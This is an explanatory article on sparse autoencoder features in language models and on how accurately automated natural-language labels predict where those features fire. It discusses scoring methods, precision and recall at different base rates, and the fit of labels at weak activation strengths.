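# How precisely do natural-language labels describe the learned features of language models?

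## What is a learned feature, and how does it get its label?

In research on the inner workings of language models, a learned feature is a direction in a model's activation space that researchers find by training a second, simpler network on the model's internal activity. A label is a short phrase, such as "coffee" or "deception", that a person or another model writes to describe what the feature responds to or stands for. Researchers now produce millions of these labels. People use them to find out what a model is processing and sometimes, more ambitiously, what it believes or intends. How much they can trust a label depends a good deal on how it was produced.

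### From neurons to directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network rewrites the list, and the model uses the final version to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list at any one point is called an activation. An activation with D numbers is a vector in D-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mix of the numbers. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but nobody can tell what one means by looking at its numbers.

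In some layers of a language model, each number is the output of a neuron, a unit that adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes the sum through a simple function. Most neurons don't respond to just one recognisable thing, so naming each neuron is not enough to explain what the numbers represent. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more unrelated things.

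The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more properties of the text than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to fit five artificial properties into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent nine times in ten, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap makes one property's presence look like a faint presence of its neighbours, but rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially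 with n, so larger spaces can hold far more properties with little overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when there are many more properties than neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out a neuron for each.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models they had trained to have activations too sparse for superposition to occur. Training can favour such neurons because they can give a lower loss. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always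 splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the finished model as it is and looks for a more readable set of directions in its activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time one of Anthropic's commercial models, and three short formulas describe how such a network works. Write **x** for an activation and F for the number of learned features, which the researchers choose in advance and set higher than D. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a strength $a_i$, which is how strongly feature i fires:

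$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot \mathbf{x} + t_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a list of D learned weights, and its product with **x** measures how well the activation matches the pattern in those weights. The learned number $t_i$ shifts the threshold for firing. ReLU turns every negative result into zero, so a feature is either silent or fires with some positive strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

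$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{c} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The reconstruction **y** is the sum of a learned constant vector **c**, which is the same for every input, and the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ to $\mathbf{d}_F$, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Most of these strengths are zero for any given input. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. Its reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so a good part of the model's activity may lie outside any feature. Roughly 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

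Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = \mathrm{mean}\left(|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|)\right)$$

The mean runs over all the training activations, and the upright bars give the length of a vector. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a charge for firing, at a price λ that the researchers set, and it keeps the number of active features low. (Multiplying by the length of the direction closes a loophole: otherwise the SAE could lower the charge by shrinking every $a_i$ and stretching every direction to match.)

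The formula doesn't measure readability, so a feature that fires on an incoherent jumble of tokens counts as good if it lowers the sum. Bricken and colleagues looked for a number that would track interpretability during training, found none that satisfied them, and relied partly on inspecting the features by eye. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with low loss tended to yield interpretable features, but they call the loss a proxy, and a tendency across whole SAEs doesn't guarantee that any single feature is interpretable. Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a model whose weights they had randomly shuffled. It still learned features, but many fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

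So training produces a numbered list of features. Templeton and colleagues named feature 31,164,353 in their largest SAE "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at the texts on which it fires.

### Automated labelling

A labeller has to describe a feature's activation profile, which is the full record of where the feature fires, and how strongly, across all texts. Nobody has the full profile, only samples of it. A sample of ten million tokens gives ten million numbers per feature, nearly all of them zero, and a label summarizes them in a few words. The label usually leaves out how strongly the feature fires, and describes where it fires only in as much detail as a noun or short clause allows.

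Human labelling is slow. The blinded annotator for Bricken and colleagues judged only 162 features and neurons. Automated labelling, in which a language model writes the label, dates back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older GPT-2. Researchers have since applied the same method to SAE features.

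Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the full labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run ten million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fires. They mark the active tokens, list the activation strengths underneath, and ask a second model what the snippets have in common. The answer is the feature's label, which they then test on other snippets. At their prices, labelling a million features cost about $200.

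Researchers can show the labeller only the snippets with the strongest activations, sample snippets from across the activation range, or combine the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. The labeller may see very little of the text around each activation. One of the methods on Neuronpedia, an open platform for looking up features, supplies 24 tokens around each point of maximum activation, plus the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes.

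The wording of the request also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues tell the labeller to be "short and concise" and not to list possible interpretations, and say that it need not mention uninformative examples. These rules are sensible for anyone who has to scan thousands of labels, but a labeller that follows them will presumably tend to return a single phrase even when the snippets fall into two distinct groups. A simple label is therefore weak evidence that the feature is simple. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, says that some neurons may behave in ways "impossible to describe succinctly", or represent concepts that people have no words for.

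The test of a label is whether a judge, usually another language model, can use it to predict where the feature fires. Three versions are common:

- In simulation scoring, the judge predicts from the label how strongly the feature fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the true strengths.
- In detection scoring, the judge reads the label and a set of whole snippets and decides for each snippet whether the feature fires in it.
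- In fuzzing scoring, the judge reads snippets with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are tokens on which the feature fires.

A label can score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues report a feature labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which fires on the word "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a judge who sees "is" marked recognises a linking verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than chance, because almost any snippet contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature.

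The mix of snippets in the test set also affects what a score means. For fuzzing, Neuronpedia uses 100 snippets on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it does not fire, then averages the judge's success rates on the two groups. A high score shows that the judge can separate two groups of equal size, which is much easier than finding the rare firing snippets in ordinary text, where most features fire less than one time in a thousand. Choosing the non-firing snippets at random makes the task easier still, because they tend to have nothing to do with the label, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder ones, on which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar direction does. A survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), also notes that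 a good simulation score may reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

### Three ways to read "coffee"

In an invented example, a sample of feature 4,071's activation profile shows it firing strongly on "espresso" and "latte", moderately on "barista", and faintly on "tea", "mug" and "7 a.m." A labeller looks at the snippets that activate it most strongly and writes "coffee". A reader could interpret that label in at least three ways.

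A label could simply be a way to find a feature again. "Coffee" is easier to remember than 4,071, which is useful on a site like Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says users can search features there and test them with their own text. For looking up a feature, a label only has to lead back to the right number, so it doesn't matter if the "coffee" feature also fires faintly on "tea", or if it has a second label. Neuronpedia lists one real feature of the model Llama 3.1 8B both as "sentences that explain the purpose of a document" and, using another method and another labelling model, as explanatory or instructional text that guides readers through information. Either phrase works for looking the feature up, but they differ as descriptions, because plenty of instructional text never explains what the document is for.

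"Coffee" is a much stronger claim when read as a description of when the feature fires. In the strict form of this reading, the feature fires on all texts about coffee and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies this strict form to neurons. Under the strict form, feature 4,071's firing on "tea" and "mug" counts against the label, as does any paragraph about a coffee harvest on which it doesn't fire. Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test labels as descriptions of when features fire.

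On the third reading, the label describes what the feature represents or does. When 4,071 fires, the model is representing coffee, or the firing pushes the model towards talk of coffee. The word "feature" makes it easy to adopt this reading without noticing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use the word both for the component inside the model and for the property of the world that the component is supposed to stand for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The number 4,071 identifies a vehicle, and on this reading "coffee" names its content.

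A feature could satisfy the second reading and fail the third. Suppose 4,071 fired on all and only texts about coffee, but its one effect was to make "cup" more likely as the next word. The label "coffee" would describe perfectly when the feature fires, but it would describe its effect poorly. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a similar case with a real feature from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. An older labelling method gave the feature the label "citation numbers". A newer method also gave the labeller the tokens that came straight after the peak activations. Every one was an 8, and the new label was "say 8". The evidence for this label was still a pattern in the sampled texts, although the label sounds like a claim about what the feature causes. Lin adds that the tokens the feature most promotes had nothing to do with the number 8.

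To find out how a feature affects the output, researchers have to intervene on the model. In steering, a researcher sets a feature's activation by hand and watches how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that the concept is present when the feature fires from the claim that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. Paulo and colleagues scored the second claim by measuring how much more probable a judge rates a label after reading text written with the feature turned up. For this test they used separate labels that describe a feature's effect on the output. Features whose ordinary labels scored badly on fuzzing tended slightly to have effect labels that scored well. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description fitted the texts on which it fired.

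Even a clean steering result would not fully settle the third reading. If turning up feature 4,071 makes the model write about coffee, we know the feature influences writing about coffee, but it might still represent the drink, the word "coffee", or the kind of scene in which people order coffee.

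## How accurately does a label predict when its feature fires?

If feature 4,071 is labeled "coffee," anyone can test the label by counting how often the feature fires on texts about coffee and on other texts. The feature may not fire on some texts about coffee, and it may fire on some texts unrelated to coffee. A label can produce few errors of one kind and many of the other, so each kind needs its own measure.

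### Label precision and label recall

A label's precision is how often the feature fires on texts that fit the label. Its recall is how often the label fits texts on which the feature fires.

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{\text{number of texts that fit and on which the feature fires}}{\text{number of texts that fit}}$$

$$\text{label recall} = \frac{\text{number of texts that fit and on which the feature fires}}{\text{number of texts on which the feature fires}}$$

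Precision is the relevant measure for predicting whether feature 4,071 will fire on a text about coffee. People who use features to find out what a model is processing, however, have nearly always seen a feature fire already and want to know whether its label fits the text, so they need the recall.

Researchers don't use these words consistently. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) both define precision and recall as above, treating the label as a prediction of the feature's firing. A researcher who thinks of the feature as a coffee detector would swap the two terms, because a detector's precision is the share of its firings that are correct. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for whether the concept is present when the feature fires, which is close to label recall, but in medical statistics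 specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. "Sensitivity" would normally mean the share of coffee texts on which the coffee detector fires, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses it for how reliably a feature fires on new texts similar to those that already activate it, a measure that needs no label. *SAGE* (2025) uses "generative accuracy" for how many of the sentences a model writes from the label activate the feature. This is nearly label precision, except that a sentence counts only if it drives the feature to at least half the maximum strength seen in ten example texts.

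Both figures also depend on which texts count as fitting the label. Over 30 per cent of Bills and colleagues' neuron labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They also can't tell whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts firing on a question mark. A judge who reads such labels generously will count more texts as fitting, which can only raise recall and will usually lower precision.

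### Why rare concepts need better labels

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 100 fit a feature's label. The feature fires on 60 of those 100 and on 60 of the other 900. The label precision (the share of texts fitting the label that make the feature fire) is 60 per cent. The label recall (the share of texts making the feature fire that fit the label) is 60 out of 120, or 50 per cent.

Suppose instead that only 10 of the 1,000 texts fit the label, but the feature still fires on 60 per cent of the texts that fit and on one in fifteen of the others.

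| | 100 texts fit | 10 texts fit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires, text fits | 60 | 6 |
| Feature fires, text doesn't fit | 60 | 66 |
| Label precision | 60% | 60% |
| Label recall | 50% | 8% |

The same bet now loses eleven times out of twelve, although the feature hasn't changed and neither has the label's precision. If *b* is the share of texts that fit the label, *p* the label precision and *q* the share of non-fitting texts on which the feature fires anyway, then

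$$\text{label recall} = \frac{pb}{pb + q(1-b)}$$

As the share of texts that fit the label (*b*) shrinks, false firings come to outnumber true ones unless the rate of firing on other texts (*q*) shrinks too. Suppose ten texts in 1,000 fit the label and the feature fires on six of them. For half of its firings to be correct, it would have to fire on 6 of the other 990 texts instead of 66. If only one text in 10,000 fit, it could fire on no more than about 6 in every 100,000 of the rest.

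A label's recall therefore depends on the mix of texts used to measure it. A "coffee" label with excellent recall on café reviews could have terrible recall on computer code, because hardly any computer code is about coffee.

### Huang and colleagues' audit of neuron labels

The clearest measurements of both figures are from 2023 and cover neurons, not SAE features. Huang and colleagues started with the labels GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (the top 0.6 per cent) whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

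To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence containing each one. They checked these sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the label.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with randomly chosen neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's labels did carry information. But they were wrong very often, even though they were the best-scoring labels out of 300,000. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday, but it failed to fire on "Thursday" and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

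The recall figure probably overstates the labels' recall on ordinary text, because the formula counts firings across the whole test set, including the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote to fit the label. Such sentences would be much rarer in ordinary text.

Among the 300 labels, the original simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score. All of these labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the score may still be useful over its full range. But it would not have helped a reader choose between two highly rated labels.

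How can a label score above 0.8 and be this inaccurate? Huang and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, the label's precision is 0.5. The simulation score, however, comes from just ten snippets, five of them the ones that activate the neuron most strongly and five picked at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the judge correctly predicts firing in each. The mistake can only come to light if one of the five random snippets happens to contain "2001". If a share *n* of all snippets contain it, the chance of that is

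$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one snippet in a thousand mentions 2001, about 0.5 per cent of draws will include such a snippet. In the rest, a label that is half wrong can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons did what their labels suggested. For example, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give one neuron the value it takes on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. For the full experiment, they grouped the labels into a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and chose tasks that depend on each one, such as converting miles or naming a country's capital. They then swapped the values of a growing share of a layer's neurons, starting with those whose labels matched the concept and had the highest scores.

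On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though it did somewhat better when the labels were about numbers. Choosing neurons by how closely their firing tracked the concept worked far better on the same tasks. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered for the task, but their labels were a poor way to find them.

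This part of the audit is harder to apply to SAE features. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way, which they took as a sign that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. Researchers turned to SAEs partly to get a better unit.

### Which scores notice a bad label?

Researchers changed the unit they label but kept much of the scoring, so it matters whether the scores reveal when a label is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires only on pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. The correct label, "pet", scores 1 on both measures,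 so recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal" and precision alone can't distinguish it from "dog".

The researchers tested the scores themselves in two ways. Both tests begin with the correct record of which inputs fit a label. In the missing labels test, they erase a random half of the fitting inputs from the record, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add random inputs until the record is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five dropped reliably enough to pass: the F1 score, the ordinary correlation coefficient, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

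Correlation passed only when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it over an ordinary sample of inputs. When they used half top-activating and half random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had, the score dropped for only about 60 per cent of real neurons in the extra labels test, which doubles the number of inputs marked as matching the label. They give this as the reason Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores among highly rated labels. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on firing and non-firing inputs as Neuronpedia's fuzzing score does, did even worse on the same test, at about 54 per cent.

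Oikarinen and colleagues ran these tests on neurons and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) in both vision and language models, but not on SAE features. If anything, the results are likely to be worse for SAE features, because they traced most of the failures to rare firing, and SAE training is designed to produce features that seldom fire. In their simulations, every score except recall distinguished an overly broad label from the right one when the neuron fired on more than 10 per cent of inputs, but the failing scores lost this ability as the neuron fired less often.

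A label that is much too broad can still score well in a balanced test. Suppose that 10 texts in 10,000 are about espresso and that a feature fires on only those ten. A labeller calls it "coffee", which describes 100 of the texts, including the espresso ones. The label has 100 per cent recall but only 10 per cent precision. In a balanced test, a judge who applies the label perfectly will say yes to every firing text and wrongly say yes to 90 of the 9,990 non-firing texts, which is less than 1 per cent. The label therefore scores about 99.5 per cent, although the feature doesn't fire on nine out of ten coffee texts. Small tests are even less likely to catch the mistake. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses ten randomly chosen non-firing sentences per feature, and in this example a sample of that size would have only about a 9 per cent chance of including any about coffee.

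Gao and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, warned that labels for SAE features tend to be too broad, with good recall but poor precision, and that a score which depends mostly on recall will not reveal this. In their example, a feature fires on "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop", but the label "stop" still gets a high score. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used labelling library, cites their work to say that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have sparser and more specific features.

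The usual remedy is to test labels on harder non-firing texts, such as those on which a feature with a similar direction fires. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses non-firing sentences that closely resemble the firing ones. It reports that existing methods produce overly broad labels and that these harder sentences expose biases in those methods. For the espresso feature, such a test would include many non-firing texts about lattes and coffee beans, and the label "coffee" would wrongly predict that the feature fires on them.

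Harder negatives make it easier to detect a broad label, but the resulting score still doesn't measure the label's precision. If every non-activating text in the test were about coffee, the balanced score for the espresso feature would fall from 99.5 to 50 per cent, while the true precision stayed at 10 per cent. To measure precision, a researcher has to collect texts that fit the label and count how many activate the feature; recall requires collecting activations from ordinary text and counting how many fit the label. Generating sentences from the label, as *SAGE* does, helps measure precision but not recall. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests built only on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow.

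### How well do SAE labels do?

Researchers do not seem to have published the precision and recall of SAE labels across ordinary text, even in papers from late 2026. They have published many scores from balanced or selected tests, and some smaller checks by hand. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera calls the validation of SAE features "largely correlational and ad hoc".

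Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a rule could score without the label, using the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software cuts each 17-token firing snippet around the feature's peak, so in 91 per cent of them the feature fires most strongly on the middle token. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

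Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in the non-firing snippets fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, still above the judges' average. The judges also showed little sign of using the shortcut. In the 16 cases per judge where the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer. Chen has therefore shown that 0.838 is much less impressive than it looks, but not that the judges' scores are spurious.

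Chen also ran simulation scoring on stretches of natural text cut at random points, so that position gave no clue. A commercial model predicted the strengths of 49 features with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels clearly help, but a correlation of 0.331 means that the predictions account for about 11 per cent of the variation in the features' strengths. Some of the shortfall may come from the predicting model rather than the labels, since the two models' results differed so much with the same kind of information.

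Comparisons with random networks raise a different doubt. According to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), Heap and colleagues found that labels score about as well for SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models as for SAEs trained on real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

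Features of a network that has learned nothing can have good labels. A random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, and a feature can respond to that pattern, as many presumably did in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues. "The word 'is'" could be a perfectly accurate label for such a feature. The random baselines are therefore compatible with labels that have high precision and recall, but they show that a high label score is not enough to conclude that a feature captures something the model has learned.

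Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability. They wanted to use the labels to train their own labelling model, so they had a language model score each label on whether the feature's example texts share a coherent pattern, how specific the label is, and how consistently the examples support it. They trained only on labels that scored well enough.

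Individual labels can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. Neuronpedia's label for another feature is about third-person singular verbs, but the feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both *SAEVerbalizer* and *SAEExplainer* propose new labelling methods, so their researchers had some reason to look for bad labels. The two features in *SAEExplainer* are case studies meant to show the new method at its best, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

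*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a test in which five medical experts used labels to predict whether features of a medical search model would fire on a passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts had predicted it would not. The labels therefore had a recall of 80 per cent (12 of the 15 passages on which the feature fired) and a precision of 100 per cent (all 12 passages on which the experts predicted it would fire).

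These features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and they fired on half of the passages, so neither figure would carry over to ordinary text. Fifteen silent passages can't rule out a small rate of false alarms, which would be enough to make precision low for a feature that rarely fires. If the experts wrongly expected firing on 1 silent passage in 100, and the feature fired on 1 passage in 1,000, the label's precision would be about 7 per cent at the same 80 per cent recall.

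Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a low score may mean that the labeller missed the pattern or that the SAE produced a feature with no clean pattern to find. They describe features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature fires instead. If the "coffee" feature didn't fire on "mocha" because another feature did, no short label could describe it exactly, and even the best one would lose some precision. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, say of scoring in general that it is hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature, and that researchers don't agree much on which benchmarks to use.

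Because there is no correct answer to check labels against, Kim and colleagues have three different models label each feature and measure how far they agree. Agreement is some evidence that a label is accurate, since three models are less likely to make the same random mistake. But all three could easily choose "coffee" where "espresso" would be more accurate, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases.

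### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of automated labelling can reply that a label is only meant as a hypothesis. Even Huang and colleagues grant that the labels they audited can be useful for exploring hypotheses about a model, provided that people who base decisions on them know the error rates. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs work best when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, and that the disappointing results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance.

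This defence is convincing when someone checks the hypothesis by other means. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to compare large collections of text, and reports that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. A feature's label may have suggested the idea, but anyone can test it by reading the models' answers and counting how often each model clarifies an ambiguity. If the label is wrong, the researcher loses only a few hours. A million labels cost $200, so producing them could be worthwhile even if few lead to correct hypotheses.

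The defence is much weaker when the firing itself is the evidence. A person who monitors a model this way records that it is processing coffee whenever its "coffee" feature fires, and never tests that hypothesis. For this use, the label needs high recall at coffee's actual frequency in the monitored texts, which researchers rarely measure.

Testing a label properly means looking for counterexamples. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* does this for features that appear to respond to reasoning, and concludes that, in the settings studied, SAEs can favour simpler patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. A label such as "reasoning" could pass every balanced test on such a feature, because random non-firing texts seldom contain those patterns without reasoning.

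## Does the label fit weak activations as well as strong ones?

The counts in the previous section treated every firing alike, but a feature can fire at different strengths. Feature 4,071 might fire at 0.9 on "espresso" and at 0.05 on "7 a.m." Researchers usually write labels from the strongest activations, and when they have checked weaker ones, the labels have mostly fit less well. Many features have far more weak activations than strong ones, so a label can correctly describe a feature's strongest activations and still be wrong about most of the texts that activate the feature.

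### Why labels come from the top of the range

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the labeller reads the ten sentences that activate a feature most strongly. Some labels are based on fewer than ten, because the researchers required only one activating sentence per feature. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) labels the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers or several models at once. Its labeller sees the ten tokens with the highest activations and 15 tokens with an activation of zero, but no tokens with activations in between. It is asked to describe the main pattern in fewer than 20 words.

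There are practical reasons for focusing on strong activations. A labeller can read only a limited number of snippets, and the strongest ones tend to share an obvious theme. Researchers also expect strong activations to have the largest effect on the model's output. Simulation scoring favours strong activations too because, as Paulo and colleagues explain, oversampling the strongest snippets gives a stable score with little computation.

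The snippets that activate a feature most strongly may be nearly identical. Suppose the top ten for feature 4,071 all come from copies of one advertisement for single-origin espresso. The labeller will reasonably write "single-origin espresso", which is too narrow even for the snippets about lattes and baristas ranked slightly lower. If the top ten are more varied, the labeller writes "coffee", which fits the stronger activations but not the faint ones on "tea" and "mug". Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations.

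### Three recall figures for one feature

How well a label seems to fit can depend heavily on which activations are checked. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, strongly on 200 and weakly on 9,800.

| | Tokens | Tokens that fit the label | Mean activation | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 190 (95%) | 0.8 | 160 |
| Weak | 9,800 | 1,960 (20%) | 0.1 | 980 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,150 (21.5%) | 0.114 | 1,140 |

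The label recall is 95 per cent among the strong activations but only 21.5 per cent overall. A third option is to count each token in proportion to how strongly the feature fires on it. If the tokens that fit have the same mean activation as the rest of their group, this gives

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{190\times 0.8 + 1{,}960\times 0.1}{200\times 0.8 + 9{,}800\times 0.1} = \frac{348}{1{,}140} \approx 31\%$$

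Weighting doesn't help this label much, because the weak activations make up 86 per cent of the feature's total activation.

The right figure for judging the label depends on whether we know how strongly the feature fired. Someone reading a list of active features with their labels but not their strengths should use 21.5 per cent. If they can also see the strength, they should use the recall at that strength, which is 95 per cent for a strong activation and 20 per cent for a weak one.

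The weighted figure instead measures how much of the feature's total activation the label accounts for. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post about the work of Templeton and colleagues, proposes this measure because removing small activations affects the model's predictions less than removing large ones. It is the right measure if a feature's effect on the model is proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues can make a strong case for this proportionality in the one-layer model they studied, where features act almost linearly on the scores for the next token. They say they have no conclusive argument for it in larger models.

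A single figure is not enough to infer content from a feature's activation. The 95 per cent figure is accurate but misleading unless the label comes with the range of activation strengths it applies to.

### Arabic, DNA and Hebrew

The clearest measurements concern a feature for Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own computer codes, so Bricken and colleagues could check the tokens automatically instead of relying on a judge. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fired. Arabic script accounted for 25 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was barely active and 98 per cent of those on which its activation was above 5.

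The label fits this feature much better than it fits the invented one. If no more than 98 per cent of tokens fitted at any strength, at most about 23 per cent of the feature's firings came from the barely active range, because a larger share would bring the overall figure below 81 per cent. Weighting by activation also favours the label here, and Bricken and colleagues report that most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. Even in the barely active range, the 25 per cent of tokens that fit is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is still good evidence of Arabic script, though it is more likely than not to be a false alarm.

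They consider three explanations for the poor fit at low strengths. The automatic check may miss real cases, such as line breaks within Arabic text. Activation may track the model's confidence, in which case weak activations should be wrong fairly often. Or the SAE may have too few features, in which case properties without their own feature could show up as weak activations of many others.

A strict test can make weak activations seem to fit a label worse than they do. For a DNA feature, ten random examples with activations above 6 were all DNA, while many weaker ones failed an automatic check that accepted only strings made up of A, T, C and G. But when Bricken and colleagues read a sample of the cases where the feature and the check disagreed, the feature was right in all but two. One sequence had failed the check because it contained a space.

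The Hebrew feature also fires weakly on text that isn't Hebrew, especially text in other languages with their own scripts. A better check would not remove this mismatch with the label.

Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to check. For a broader sample, their blinded annotator scored 162 features and neurons at different activation strengths. The researchers divided each one's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 bands of equal width, and the annotator scored 412 bands in all. The median feature band scored 12, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Stronger bands were more consistent with the annotator's interpretation than weaker ones.

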